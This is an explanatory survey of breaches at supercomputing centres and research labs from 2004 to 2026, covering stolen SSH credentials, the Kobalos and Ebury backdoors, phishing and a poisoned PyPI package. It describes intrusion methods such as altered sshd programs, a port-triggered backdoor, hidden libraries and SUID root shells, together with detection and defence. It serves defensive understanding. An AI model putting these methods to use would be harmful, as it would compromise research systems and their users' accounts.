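### New passwords stolen within days

The National Supercomputer Centre in Linköping, Sweden, went further and disabled every account. In *Security breach*, Nixon (2004) told the center's users on 16 June that someone had logged in with stolen passwords and in a couple of cases had gained elevated rights. The thief had apparently captured the passwords when users logged in to Linköping from compromised computers at Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg. The center sent out new passwords on paper. Nixon did not say why, but the intruder in San Diego was reading email and could not have read passwords sent on paper.

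Six days later the center found another intrusion. In *Yet another intrusion* (2004), Nixon wrote that the intruder had apparently used an account "whose brand new password had been stolen, again". Presumably the user had typed it into a doctored SSH program, since Nixon also asked everyone to check their SSH programs. Linköping disconnected from all other networks while staff examined every machine. The disconnection also cut off its means of telling users what was going on.

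*System status* (Nixon, 2004) reported that by 29 June the Linköping center was mailing out passwords for a second time and its cluster Monolith was still down for analysis. Karlsson, in *Monolith is once again back in service*, apologized for the "long service stop" and told users that the attackers were still stealing passwords at a number of academic sites. San Diego had reinstalled single workstations in hours, but the two recoveries are not directly comparable because Linköping had a whole center to check. At both centers, a new password protected an account only until its owner typed it on a compromised machine, and a center cannot inspect its users' machines at other institutions.

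### The passwords to Cisco

In May 2004 the intruder used the same technique to get into the network of Cisco Systems, which makes many of the routers that direct internet traffic. Markoff and Bergman (2005), in *Internet Attack Called Broad and Long Lasting by Investigators*, report that a small team of security specialists from the supercomputer laboratories was investigating the break-ins there when it saw the intruder capture passwords to Cisco's computers. A legitimate user had typed them on a machine with a doctored SSH program. The team warned Cisco, but the intruder took the code for the routers' Internetwork Operating System (IOS) almost immediately, before the company could respond.

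Part of the code soon appeared online. The Register's *Sweden to prosecute alleged Cisco, NASA hacker* (2010) mentions reports that about 800 megabytes appeared in chat channels, but iTnews' *Swedish hacker indicted for Cisco attack* reports that the thief posted only 2.5 of the 800 megabytes, as proof. Cisco said the publication did not increase the risk to its customers, and Markoff and Bergman found no evidence that anyone had used the code in an attack. One investigator guessed that the thief had wanted to impress people in the chat rooms he visited.

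That month investigators also installed monitoring software on the University of Minnesota's network, which the intruder was using as a base. In two days of monitoring, he tried to enter more than 100 locations and became root at more than 50. Using stolen passwords and working exploits, he did far better than the LBL intruder had by guessing, although the two counts measure different things.

The intruder, or someone speaking for him, used the name Stakkato. He sent taunting emails to Wren Montgomery, a geophysics graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, whose computer he had entered. He boasted to her that he had stolen blueprints of the F-18 fighter from a naval air station. A Navy spokesman said that any attempt there had been too minor to generate a report. White Sands Missile Range partly confirmed another of his claims, acknowledging unauthorized access but saying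 that he had obtained only weather forecasts. Montgomery lost her files and a year and a half of email. She suspected that she had provoked him by calling him a "quaint hacker" in a message to system administrators, which he read.

### The case against Stakkato

Staff at NCSA traced the attacks by hand from one compromised machine to the next, through several American sites and then France and Croatia, to a 16-year-old in Sweden, as James Barlow of NCSA recounts in Fordham University's *Done in by Love*. Investigators at first took seriously the possibility that a foreign state was behind the attacks, according to Ricker and colleagues, and at its peak the case occupied 50 federal agents. Participants estimated the cost in the millions of dollars, most of it for the time staff spent investigating, notifying users and rebuilding machines.

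Swedish authorities charged the teenager, who lived in Uppsala, in March 2005. A lower court acquitted him, but the Svea Court of Appeal convicted him in November 2007 of breaking into university systems in Linköping, Umeå and Uppsala, the NZ Herald reported. He received a suspended sentence. The Local's *FBI investigates Swedish hacker* (2007) puts the damages at 181,467 kronor, about $28,100, and Computerworld New Zealand at more than 200,000 kronor. He maintained his innocence, and his lawyer objected that nobody had established a link between his client's computer and the ones attacked. The head of the Swedish police's computer crime unit thought he had done it for fun, for the challenge, and to use the machines' computing power.

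American prosecutors brought their own case on 5 May 2009. The US Department of Justice's *Swedish National Charged with Hacking and Theft of Trade Secrets* (2009) describes five counts, three involving Cisco and two involving computers at NASA's Ames Research Center and its supercomputing division. None concerned San Diego, Stanford or TeraGrid, so the identification of the intruder at those sites rests on the investigators' trace.

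Sweden does not extradite its citizens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Stakkato to be tried in Sweden for Cisco hack*, and the American case never came to trial. In February 2010, Sweden agreed to take over the prosecution, as the US Department of Justice announced in *Kingdom of Sweden Accepts Request for Transfer of Prosecution* (2010). The Swedish prosecutor still had to decide whether to charge him. The Register reported that Swedish law let her decline if his earlier sentence was also sufficient for the new crimes.

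She may well have declined, since *Our Current Threat Environment* (Nixon 2013), a talk on attacks against research computing, mentions only the earlier conviction, for six intrusions. Nixon also said that 90 percent of the incidents in his community still came from stolen or weak SSH credentials, and that intruders who became root almost always exploited flaws that already had patches.

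## Breaches at national laboratories and national computing centers

Nixon was describing centers whose users log in over SSH. National laboratories run such machines too, but they also employ thousands of people who read email and browse the web, and since 2007 intruders have repeatedly used email and websites to get in. They mostly took documents and personal records from office computers. In 2026 intruders targeted the supercomputing centers themselves. Operators in South Africa and Japan confirmed break-ins, and an anonymous seller offered ten petabytes of data that the seller said came from a center in Tianjin, China.

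### How a laboratory separates its networks

The laboratories of the US Department of Energy generally keep work of different sensitivity on separate networks. Classified work runs on machines with no connection to the internet, so an outsider cannot log in even with a valid password. The supercomputers that university researchers use are on an open-science network, which has to accept logins from all over the world. Email, staff records, accounts and employees' workstations are on a business network.

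The barrier around classified work is largely physical. The business and open-science networks are usually divided only by firewall rules and separate logins, and many employees use both networks. An administrator may read email on the same workstation she uses to log in to a supercomputer, and a program planted on that workstation could capture her password. When a laboratory announces that it lost no classified data, it therefore describes only its best-protected network, and Lawrence Berkeley could have made the same announcement about its 1986 breach.

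### Email to the staff of Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, a reported victim of the 2004 intruder, faced a different kind of attack on 29 October 2007. Someone sent staff emails that looked like official messages, according to a lab statement quoted in InformationWeek (Claburn, 2007). When an employee opened the attachment or followed the link, a program installed itself and let the sender copy information from the employee's computer. Sending deceptive emails written for a particular group of people is called spear phishing. CRN's *Cyber Thieves Attack Oak Ridge Lab* gives an estimate of 1,100 attempts to steal data through seven such emails.

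The intruders may have copied a database with the names, Social Security numbers and birth dates of everyone who visited the lab between 1990 and 2004. Munger (2007) reported in the Knoxville News Sentinel that the lab sent about 12,000 letters to possible victims. In a letter to staff on 3 December, the lab's director, Thom Mason, said the attack appeared to be part of a coordinated attempt on numerous laboratories. Vaas writes in *Phishing Attack Hits National Labs* that news accounts named Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, as another target. FBI and Department of Homeland Security officials told ABC News that they believed the attacks came from China (*Hackers Launch Cyberattack on Federal Labs*, 2007). Investigators could not determine whether a government or a private group was responsible.

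The visitor database was not classified, and CBS News' *Phishing At Top Lab Lands A Big One* quotes the lab as saying that the intruders had compromised "no classified data of any kind". International Business Times' *Hackers Break In to Top U.S. Military Lab* attributes a narrower claim to Mason, that they had compromised no classified data on the lab's supercomputer. The newspaper may have added the mention of the supercomputer. It also wrongly calls Oak Ridge a military laboratory.

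The lab's second large phishing attack began on 7 April 2011, with an email about employee benefits that claimed to come from the human resources department. Thomas Zacharia, the deputy director, told Wired that about 530 of some 5,000 employees received the email and 57 followed its link to a web page that exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer (quoted in The Hacker News, 2011). The attack worked on two machines. Threatpost reports 573 recipients and describes the flaw as a zero-day, one that attackers exploit before the vendor has issued a fix.

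The email went to 530 recipients and infected two machines, a rate below 0.4 percent, but one infection was enough for the attacker. Staff found the malware on one machine in the week of 11 April. By Friday, 15 April, they had found several infected systems and signs that the malware had tried to send data out, so they shut down the mail server and all internet access, eWeek reported. The malware may have spread from the first two machines to others, or the counts of "two" and "several" may come from different stages of the investigation. Email came back on the evening of 19 April, according to Route Fifty (2011). Internet access was still off ten days after the shutdown.

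Accounts of how much data Oak Ridge National Laboratory lost differ by a factor of several hundred. *Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Hacked in Spear-Phishing Attack* (2011), a blog summary of press reports, puts the loss at "a few megabytes". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Oak Ridge National Laboratory*, an entry in a database of state-sponsored attacks, puts it at about one gigabyte and names China as the suspected sponsor. Either amount could include many documents, but a large simulation can produce thousands of times as much data. A spokeswoman told Route Fifty that the attackers had built the malware to collect technical information and send it out of the lab.

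Oak Ridge's supercomputer at the time was Jaguar, one of the fastest in the world. Threatpost reports that Jaguar appeared unaffected and that officials believed the attackers were after the lab's business systems. The separation of networks may have protected Jaguar, but the attack was a weak test of that separation, because staff cut the connection eight days after the email arrived and nobody has reported that the intruders tried to reach the machine.

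### Web pages and guessed passwords

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State discovered an intrusion on 1 July 2011, the Friday before a holiday weekend. Jerry Johnson, the lab's chief information officer, later described the attack at a conference covered by Dark Reading. The intruders used a flaw in one of the lab's public web servers to plant code that attacked the computers of people who visited the site, so they did not need to email the lab's staff. The code exploited a flaw with no available fix in Adobe Flash, then a common browser plug-in, according to an earlier Dark Reading report reposted by djtechnocrat (2011) in *APT*.

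The intruders explored the lab's network for weeks from the workstations they infected, according to G5 Cyber Security's *Exec Share Lessons Learned From Recent Cyberattack*, a summary of Johnson's talk. The Oak Ridge intruders had less time. Once staff found the intruders, the lab shut down most of its internal services, including email, SharePoint (Microsoft's document-sharing system), wireless and voicemail. It disconnected its network and reinstalled its systems before going back online, i360Gov reports. These accounts mention a web server, workstations and office services, but none connects the intruders to a supercomputer.

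Johnson spoke of two separate attacks. Carr (2011) reported in *Three U.S. National Labs Attacked on July 1* that an attack on the Battelle Memorial Institute, a contractor that manages several of the department's laboratories, also affected Pacific Northwest and one lab he did not name. Battelle and Pacific Northwest shut down their mail servers and internet access. If a contractor's network is connected to those of the laboratories it runs, an intruder could move through it from one laboratory to another, much as intruders moved among the academic centers through shared users.

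AIST, a Japanese national research institute, discovered a break-in on 6 February 2018. According to its official report, *産総研の情報システムに対する不正なアクセスに関する報告* (2018), the intruder stole employees' login names, guessed passwords, and used them to enter the institute's internal systems. The intruder then used servers there as stepping stones, and stole or read files on the internal servers and the cloud email system. The leaked information included unpublished research. AIST stopped its business systems and cut its internet connection, as the American laboratories had.

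These intruders wanted documents, while the 2004 intruder mostly wanted access to more machines. An intruder who wants documents often does not need root on a supercomputer, because the employee whose workstation he controls can already open them. Stronger login rules on the supercomputer would not stop him. But he has to send the documents out, and at Oak Ridge, staff cut the connection partly because of an attempt to transfer data.

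### The ten petabytes from Tianjin

A supercomputing center can also hold valuable data, because its customers leave their inputs and results on its disks. The National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin opened in 2009 and has more than 6,000 clients, including aircraft manufacturers and defense institutions. In early February 2026 an account called FlamingChina posted sample files on Telegram and claimed to have more than 10 petabytes of data from the center. Goel (2026), in *China's supercomputing centre may have suffered major data breach*, cites a CNN report that the seller wanted possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars for the full set and less for smaller portions. She notes that nobody has confirmed the claims.

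Інше ТВ's *Секретні моделі зброї та радарів* (2026), a Ukrainian report, describes the samples in the most detail. They included screenshots of internal directories, user accounts, radar test results and simulations of munitions striking targets. One file, marked secret for ten years, held a long report on 2025 tests of bunker-busting munitions. Others contained digital models of an aircraft carrier and of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher.

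The researchers who examined the samples found them credible. In *China's Tianjin Supercomputing Center hit by 'unprecedented' cyber breach*, Tahir (2026) quotes Dakota Cary, a consultant on China at the security firm SentinelOne, as saying that they were "exactly what I would expect to see from the supercomputing center". But some news reports treated this as proof of the whole claim. Tahir's summary states as fact that the group stole over 10 petabytes. Republic World's *10 Petabytes Stolen, Missiles Exposed?* is more careful and says that nobody has independently verified the full dataset. Genuine samples show that someone obtained files from the center or one of its clients, but not how many.

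The seller told Marc Hofer, a security researcher who contacted him on Telegram, that he had entered through a compromised VPN domain. Hofer relayed this claim to CNN, according to SlashGear's *Alleged Supercomputer Hack Could Be The Biggest Breach In China's History*. A VPN, or virtual private network, gives remote users an encrypted connection into an internal network. The seller then supposedly used a botnet, a group of machines he controlled, to copy the data out in small amounts over about six months.

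Taking ten petabytes in six months would mean sending out about 55 terabytes a day, or 5 gigabits per second without a break. Dividing the traffic among many machines avoids a peak on any one connection but does not reduce the total. A center that delivers simulation results to thousands of clients may send out a lot of data every day, which could hide some of the theft, but anyone who compared monthly totals would probably have seen the increase. Інше ТВ reports similar doubts among experts, who said that such a theft would need long-term access and perhaps an insider's help.

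The cost of storage also casts doubt on the claim. Ten petabytes would fill 500 disks of 20 terabytes each, which would cost well over $100,000 at a few hundred dollars per disk, so the asking price looks low for a complete copy. The seller may have much less data and have inflated the number to raise the price, a possibility Інше ТВ also mentions. Neither Tahir nor SlashGear reports any statement from the center, and until the center or an independent examiner accounts for the rest, the samples are the only part of the claim supported by evidence.

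### Fugaku and its users' keys

Two other national centers confirmed break-ins in 2026, and intruders reached users' login credentials at both. South Africa's main research supercomputer, Lengau, went offline after an intrusion at the end of May. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, which runs it, said the breach appeared to have affected user credentials and authentication keys, according to The Citizen's *Cybersecurity breach forces SA's supercomputer offline*.

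Fugaku, a supercomputer in Kobe belonging to the Japanese research institute RIKEN, was the world's fastest from June 2020 until 2022. Between 10 and 13 November, intruders got into RIKEN's systems through a public web page that showed the machine's operating status. The page presumably gets its figures from servers inside the center, which would make its web server a useful place to start. RIKEN was still determining the exact method when it announced the breach. The intruders then entered the internal network that staff use to run the supercomputer and tampered with several servers. Haslam (2026), in *Japan's most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked*, reports that they installed unauthorized software on some of those servers.

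A contractor that maintained the operations system noticed suspicious traffic on 12 November. Staff confirmed the intrusion the next afternoon and shut Fugaku down at 4:30 a.m. on 14 November (Jiji Press, *利用者の個人情報流出か*). They canceled all running and waiting jobs, isolated the affected systems and replaced the administrators' keys (*Суперкомпьютер Fugaku взломали через публичную веб-страницу*, 2026). The breach may have exposed the data of 4,222 Fugaku users and 375 users of RIKYU, a smaller RIKEN machine for AI in science.

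In the American laboratory cases the intruders were on office networks, but at Fugaku they were on the network that controls the supercomputer. From there they could reach users' home directories, which may hold research data and keys for other systems. On 16 November RIKEN said it knew of no concrete case of research results leaking. Mynavi News' *スパコン速度、中国「霊晟」が連覇 理研「富岳」不正アクセス被害* (2026) reports that by 20 November RIKEN had confirmed that some users' files and credentials were stolen and that more may have been.

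The intruders took 430 private keys, including SSH keys for outside supercomputers and cloud services, and 233 of them, or 54 percent, had no passphrase, according to ServerNews' *Из систем суперкомпьютера Fugaku украдены сотни закрытых ключей*. About twenty years earlier, a survey by Schechter and colleagues had found that 62 percent of keys lacked one. The two groups of keys are not strictly comparable, but the Fugaku figure gives little sign that users have become much more careful. If only one in twenty of the unprotected keys still opened an account elsewhere, the intruders could have used about a dozen of them to reach other systems.

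RIKEN found that someone had tried to connect to outside systems with stolen credentials. It contacted the operators of other supercomputers whose credentials might have been on the affected servers, but had not confirmed a break-in at any of them, according to TechRadar's *Japanese supercomputer hit by suspected cyberattack*.

Five years earlier, RIKEN's *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」セキュリティホワイトペーパー* (2021) had made the center responsible for the computer, its storage, software and network, and users responsible for their own data, accounts and credentials. But the intruders got in through the center's web page and took users' keys. Users who had set strong passphrases were much better protected, though no user could have secured the web page.

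The division also complicated the cleanup. RIKEN cancelled every key that opened Fugaku but could not cancel the stolen keys at other centers, so it asked users to revoke them there. As of 24 November, it had not decided when to restart the machine.

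## Malware that steals SSH credentials from research servers: Kobalos and Ebury

The intruders at Fugaku copied private keys from disk, though strong passphrases still protected some of them. An intruder who alters the SSH program also gets the passphrase, because users type it into the program. The 2004 intruder did this at several American centers. Since then, security researchers have analyzed two professional tools of the same kind. Kobalos infected a few dozen machines, many of them in research networks, and Ebury has infected hundreds of thousands of servers of every sort.

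### What an altered SSH program can record

When a researcher on a login node connects to another center, the SSH client on that node has the address, port and username, takes the password or passphrase the researcher types, and decrypts the private key in memory. An altered client can save these details and then connect as usual, so the researcher sees nothing wrong.

An altered copy of the SSH server program, `sshd`, can record passwords but not private keys. Because `sshd` also decides who may log in, intruders alter it to create a backdoor, a hidden entrance that works without a valid account. Changing every user's password does not close the backdoor, and neither does fixing the flaw that first gave the intruder root access.

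Replacing either program for all users requires root access. An attacker gains more by doing this on a login node than on most servers, because hundreds of people with accounts elsewhere use the same SSH client.

### Kobalos

The Slovak security company ESET announced Kobalos in February 2021. The program is about 25 kilobytes long, runs on Linux, FreeBSD and Solaris, and lets its operators read and write files and run commands. According to *A Wild Kobalos Appears* (M.Léveillé and Sanmillan, 2021), the operators usually hid it by compiling it into a new copy of `sshd`, built from the same version of the source code that the machine already ran. Ordinary logins still worked after they replaced the original with this copy.

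A network connection has a port number at each end, and the client's operating system normally picks the client's port from a large range. The altered `sshd` checked the client's port on every new connection. If it was 55201, Kobalos took over the connection and required a private key and a 32-byte password. Otherwise, the login proceeded normally.

ESET used this check to search for victims by connecting to SSH servers across the internet from the same port and looking for the backdoor's reaction. Its researchers found tens of infected machines and notified the owners. In Europe the victims included university networks, high-performance computers, a hosting company and a marketing agency. One of the high-performance computers had almost a petabyte of storage. The researchers also found infections at an internet provider in Asia and, in North America, on government machines, on personal servers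 and at a company that sells security software. The true number was probably higher, because the scan could not detect versions of Kobalos that ran outside `sshd` or reach machines behind a firewall.

Every copy of Kobalos contains the code for a command server, which the operators can turn on with a single command. They can then build further copies that report to that machine. Criminals often rent a command server instead, which the hosting company can shut down. The operators of Kobalos can also pass their connections through several infected machines in a row, so that the administrators of the last one see only the address of another victim. On a cluster, an infected login node could give them access to servers that can't be reached directly from the internet.

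On most of the infected machines that ESET examined, the operators had also replaced the SSH client. The new client recorded the address, port, username and password of each outgoing login in a file whose name resembled those of ordinary system files. It was much cruder than Kobalos and disguised the file's contents only by adding 123 to each byte. A later version could send the passwords over the network and stored the victim machine's name in its settings, presumably so that the operators knew where each password came from.

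M.Léveillé and Sanmillan think Kobalos spread partly through stolen passwords. If students or researchers from several universities used the same altered SSH client, the operators could have collected logins for all of those universities, which would explain the many academic victims. But nobody saw how the operators first gained root access. Some of the machines ran old or unpatched systems, so the operators may have used a known flaw instead.

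The operators' aim is also unknown. Administrators of the affected high-performance computers saw no cryptocurrency mining or other heavy computation, and the only other malware they found was the altered client. ESET had no recordings of the operators at work. ESET also does not know how old Kobalos is. The first confirmed infection dates from late 2019, but the program contains unused references to Windows 3.11 and Windows 95 and relies on a 512-bit encryption key, a size that mathematicians first broke in 1999. M.Léveillé and Sanmillan say someone may have added the Windows references to mislead analysts.

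Kobalos was the earliest of three campaigns that hit high-performance computers between late 2019 and mid-2020. The second mined cryptocurrency, and the third, the most widespread, had no purpose that investigators could identify. After months of work, ESET and the affected centers could not say whether the three were connected. Some of the attacks came from the same internet addresses, but the tools and the level of skill differed. The shared addresses are weak evidence of a connection, since separate groups could have broken into the same machine and attacked from it.

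Investigators also had little evidence. According to the incident teams that worked with ESET, most of the affected computing centers were poorly prepared to reconstruct an intrusion. The attackers had also forged the dates on the files they replaced. MITRE ATT&CK's *Kobalos* (2021), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, states that the malware can remove all command history. M.Léveillé and Sanmillan report only that infected machines held no command history from the attack.

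### Ebury

The operators of Ebury want money. The malware has been in use since at least 2009, and ESET described the operation around it in 2014 under the name Windigo. Police arrested one member of the group at the Finnish-Russian border in 2015, and he pleaded guilty in the United States two years later, but the rest carried on. In 2021 the Dutch police asked ESET for help with a cryptocurrency theft. The police later seized a server that held the group's backups, including a list of its victims.

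M.Léveillé (2024), in *Ebury is alive but unseen*, counts almost 400,000 servers infected since 2009, of which more than 100,000 were still infected in late 2023. Most of these came from one incident that year, when the group behind Ebury broke into a large American hosting company and infected 70,000 of its servers. Before then, ESET had found about 40,000 servers infected each time it measured. Excluding such mass infections, the group added about 200 servers a month before 2012 and more than 1,600 a month after 2020. M.Léveillé believes it gained most of these with credentials stolen from servers it already controlled.

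The best-known victim is kernel.org, the site that distributes the source code of Linux. Ebury was on at least four of the Linux Foundation's servers at some time between 2009 and 2011, and probably stayed on two of them for as long as two years. The intruders copied the files that held encrypted passwords for 551 users and obtained the readable passwords of 275, probably both by guessing them and by recording what people typed. Universities have also been victims, but M.Léveillé does not think the group prefers any sector. It makes money from spam, advertising, stolen credit card numbers and cryptocurrency, and a university's server is as useful as any other for some of these.

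Ebury's operators usually leave the SSH programs unchanged and replace `libkeyutils`, a small shared library that both the client and the server load when they start, or make it load another library. Ebury then records the address, the username, and the password or the key with its passphrase, and keeps them in memory instead of in a file. The operators collect the credentials with automated scripts. If the operators do not return for two weeks, Ebury sends the credentials out in packets that look like DNS requests, the queries computers use to look up internet addresses. ESET watched one infected test server for a month and counted 57 connections from the operators.

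The scripts also take private keys and `known_hosts` files. The group has collected 4.8 million entries from such files. In about two million of them, OpenSSH had hashed the machine's name to hide it, but the group recovered 40 percent of those names. That gave it about 800,000 more names to try with the keys and passwords it had found alongside them. The group also reads the server's record of incoming logins to get the addresses of the machines that users connected from.

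The Ebury group also uses a script that finds credential stealers planted by competing criminals and collects the credentials those programs have saved. A password that one group stole from a university may therefore end up with another group that plans to use it quite differently.

Since at least 2022 the group has also intercepted logins inside data centers. From an infected server, it redirects local network traffic so that connections to a neighboring server go to a machine that records passwords. ESET counted more than 200 targets in 34 countries, many of them chosen because they might hold cryptocurrency. If the victim has logged in to the server before, SSH warns that the server's key has changed. Many people typed their password anyway because all other services on the server had stopped responding, so they thought it was broken and were in a hurry to get in. A key login fails during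 such an attack because the interceptor can't use the signature, but M.Léveillé found that some administrators then went back to a password.

### Checking a machine that may be lying

File integrity checking compares system programs with known good copies. It detects Kobalos, which replaces whole programs, as long as the center compares the files' contents and not their dates. The check can miss Ebury, which since 2017 has loaded itself into every shell that a user starts over SSH and into the programs run from that shell. When an administrator lists the library directory from such a shell, Ebury's altered functions hide the malicious file and show the original one. They also hide Ebury's process and its traces in memory.

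M.Léveillé therefore advises administrators to check from a session that does not depend on `sshd`, such as the machine's own console or a shell started through systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux machines. Even an accurate listing may mislead, because on some systems the operators installed a complete package that they had signed themselves. A check against the package manager's records would then compare the malicious library with itself. When defenders advised checking the size of `libkeyutils`, the operators moved most of the code to another file, so that the library barely grew. ESET has published a detection script but expects newer versions of the malware to evade it, and has added a second program that looks for this kind of hiding in general. A center can avoid the hiding by computing checksums after starting the machine from a clean disk, but it has to restart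 the machine to do so.

A sensor on the center's internet connection can record signs of both Kobalos and Ebury that an intruder on the server cannot change. In a normal SSH connection, both sides begin by sending a readable line with their software version. Kobalos omits this line, so ESET recommends looking for connections to the SSH port that lack it. Ebury's operators hide their password and commands in the line, which then contains a string of seemingly random characters where the name of a program should be. Copying logs to another server preserves records of logins with stolen passwords, which Ebury's operators otherwise delete, but it doesn't capture their use of the backdoor because Ebury turns off logging at that point.

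M.Léveillé recommends reinstalling the whole system after an infection, as Stanford also recommended in 2004, and treating every password and key that was on it as stolen, including encrypted ones.

### Theft on the researcher's own machine

An intruder needs root access to alter SSH on a shared server, but a malicious software package can steal credentials without it. Researchers download most of their software from public registries, such as Python's PyPI, and a package runs with the permissions of the person who uses it. It can read anything that person can read, including their SSH keys and the access tokens their programs use for cloud services.

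On 30 April 2026 someone published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a popular library for training neural networks. The developers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), states that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that appeared to harvest credentials. It told users to assume that their machines were compromised, rebuild them, and replace all SSH keys, tokens and other secrets. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that the code also published infected versions of other packages, which makes it a worm. It spreads from one developer's packages to the next developer's machine, much as an intruder moves from center to center through shared users.

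Sonatype attributes the incident to a compromise of the publisher's account, but the developers were still investigating the cause when they last updated their advisory on 12 May. The attacker's identity is even less clear. Press reports connected the code to a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, named after the Shai-Hulud worm that had spread through npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, in 2025. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* notes that the connection rests on technical similarities. A group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility, but nobody has verified the claim, and it could be a false flag.

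Computing centers have begun to warn their users about such packages. In *The Best Time to Rotate Your Credentials Is Now*, a talk for the Czech supercomputing community, Regéciová lists PyTorch Lightning with several other recent compromises. They include LiteLLM, which programs use to call language models, and three security products: the scanners Trivy and KICS and the command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden. Researchers who installed the security products to protect themselves could have lost their credentials through them.

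This kind of theft is harder for a center to detect than Kobalos or Ebury. It may happen on a laptop or a build system, a server that compiles and tests software automatically and often holds tokens for publishing it. Even if the researcher installs the package on the login node, the system's own programs stay unchanged, so they pass every integrity check. The center may learn of the theft only when someone uses the stolen key.

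Regéciová advises users not to install a new version on the day it appears. This gives others time to find malicious code and the registry time to withdraw it, though it would not work if everyone waited. Specifying the exact version of every package, as the PyTorch Lightning developers recommended with version 2.6.1, keeps a build from automatically fetching a bad release, but it also delays security fixes.

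### Hardware keys and second factors

Centers can keep private keys off the disk to reduce what a thief gains. Regéciová recommends security keys that follow the FIDO2 standard, which are small devices that sign login requests and never release the private key. A malicious package then has no usable key file to steal, and an altered client gets only a signature that is good for one connection. However, once the researcher has logged in, an altered client can still send commands over the open connection, for example to add the intruder's public key to `authorized_keys`.

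ESET also recommends multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a one-time code. But M.Léveillé writes that few administrators use MFA for SSH, because no popular Linux distribution turns it on by default and setting it up takes manual work.

A second factor does nothing on a server that already has one of these backdoors, because Kobalos takes over a connection before `sshd` authenticates the user and Ebury skips the normal login. An attacker who intercepts a login in progress may be able to relay the code before it expires, but cannot do this with a FIDO2 signature. Services that accept access tokens generally require nothing else, because the tokens exist so that programs can work when nobody is there to type a code. A stolen token works until it expires or its owner learns of the theft and cancels it.

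## The 2020 attacks on European supercomputers

In the second week of May 2020, administrators across Europe found that intruders had logged in to their supercomputers with researchers' stolen SSH credentials and gained root access. More than a dozen centers cut off their users, most of them within six days, and one machine did not return to service until September. The attacks appear to be the most widespread of the three campaigns that, according to ESET, targeted research computing between late 2019 and mid-2020. The technology press reported the attacks as cryptocurrency mining, but several affected centers doubted or denied this. Nobody has publicly shown who the intruders were or what they wanted.

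### Six days of closures

In *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security*, Jennifer Buchmüller (2020) told a conference that the intruders had entered many European centers between November 2019 and March 2020, from national machines to those of single universities. She heads scientific computing at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which ran two of the affected clusters. If her dates are right, the intruders were in these systems for between six weeks and six months before any center raised a public alarm.

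On 11 May 2020, the team that ran ARCHER, the British national supercomputer in Edinburgh, closed it to users because of a "security exploitation" on its login nodes. Jobs already running or queued continued, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack Hits ARCHER Supercomputer in UK* (2020). The high-performance computing center in Stuttgart shut down its flagship, Hawk, on the same day, as Defense Mirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked* (2020) reports. *IT security incident*, a notice from bwHPC, which coordinates university supercomputing in the state of Baden-Württemberg, listed Hawk and four other systems as unavailable: ForHLR II and bwUniCluster 2.0 in Karlsruhe, JUSTUS in Ulm and BinAC in Tübingen.

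Local notices show that the large sites closed over most of a week, though some press accounts say they all went offline within hours. Bath closed its cluster on 13 May. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ), near Munich, shut out external users on 14 May, according to LMU's *NOTE* (2020), a message to users at one of the city's universities. ITPro's *Supercomputers across Europe taken down by crypto-mining malware* gives the same date for the Jülich research center and the Technical University of Dresden. By then two of Europe's largest machines were inaccessible: SuperMUC at LRZ, with about 300,000 processor cores, and JUWELS at Jülich, with about 120,000. On 16 May the Swiss national center announced that it had detected malicious activity and closed external access. It continued to calculate weather forecasts for the Swiss meteorological service, according to CSCS (2020).

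The intruders also reached systems other than supercomputers. The computing center in Kaiserslautern found traces on its cluster and on several other Linux systems, according to RHRK's *World-wide attack on HPC infrastructure* (2020), and shut down two terminal servers, a project management system and a server for software versions. HZDR, a research center in Dresden, found four affected machines, including its staff's file-exchange server. HZDR's *Instance-wide removal of SSH public keys* (2020) announced to users on 15 May that staff would delete everyone's SSH keys at noon that day. The deletion included keys on GitLab, where the center kept its software projects.

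There is no reliable count of victims. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* cites a Spiegel journalist who counted at least nine attacked supercomputers in Germany, six of them offline. The notices and press reports together name more than a dozen German systems. But sites also closed machines that intruders may never have entered. Isambard, a regional machine in the west of England, went offline although its staff had found no evidence of a break-in, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). The center in Linköping, which had twice replaced its users' passwords in 2004, blocked logins to two clusters as a precaution. Engström (2020), in *Security precautions due to recent HPC intrusions abroad*, told users that the center had not been hit and had used the pause to install updates.

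### What the intruders collected

The paper behind Buchmüller's talk (Buchmüller, Raffeiner and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest first-hand description of the method. In every attack on these HPC systems, the intruders first logged in over SSH with credentials stolen from a legitimate user. They then became root and left a backdoor that would make any user root. The backdoor was a setuid (SUID) program owned by root, so it ran with root's rights.

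With root access they could read everyone's files, and they took whatever might open another account:

- SSH private keys
- the file `/etc/shadow`, which holds hashed passwords and which only root can read
- passwords extracted from files and from running services
- the databases of password managers such as KeePass
- configuration files in which users had written passwords, for instance for VNC, a remote desktop program
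- shell histories

Buchmüller said the attackers searched the SSH server's logs, users' SSH settings and shell histories to find other systems where these credentials worked. On some systems they had altered the SSH programs to capture credentials, as did the 2004 attackers and the operators of Kobalos.

The intruders immediately used private keys that had no passphrase. Buchmüller and colleagues also found hints that the intruders had used dedicated machines to try to crack the passphrases of other keys. Attackers could target a stolen password database in the same way, and one correct guess might give them access to dozens of accounts.

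Karlsruhe also found that the intruders had broken into some users' workstations and laptops, and into external servers that submit jobs automatically. Nobody learned how they got into those. Such servers are likely to hold keys without passphrases.

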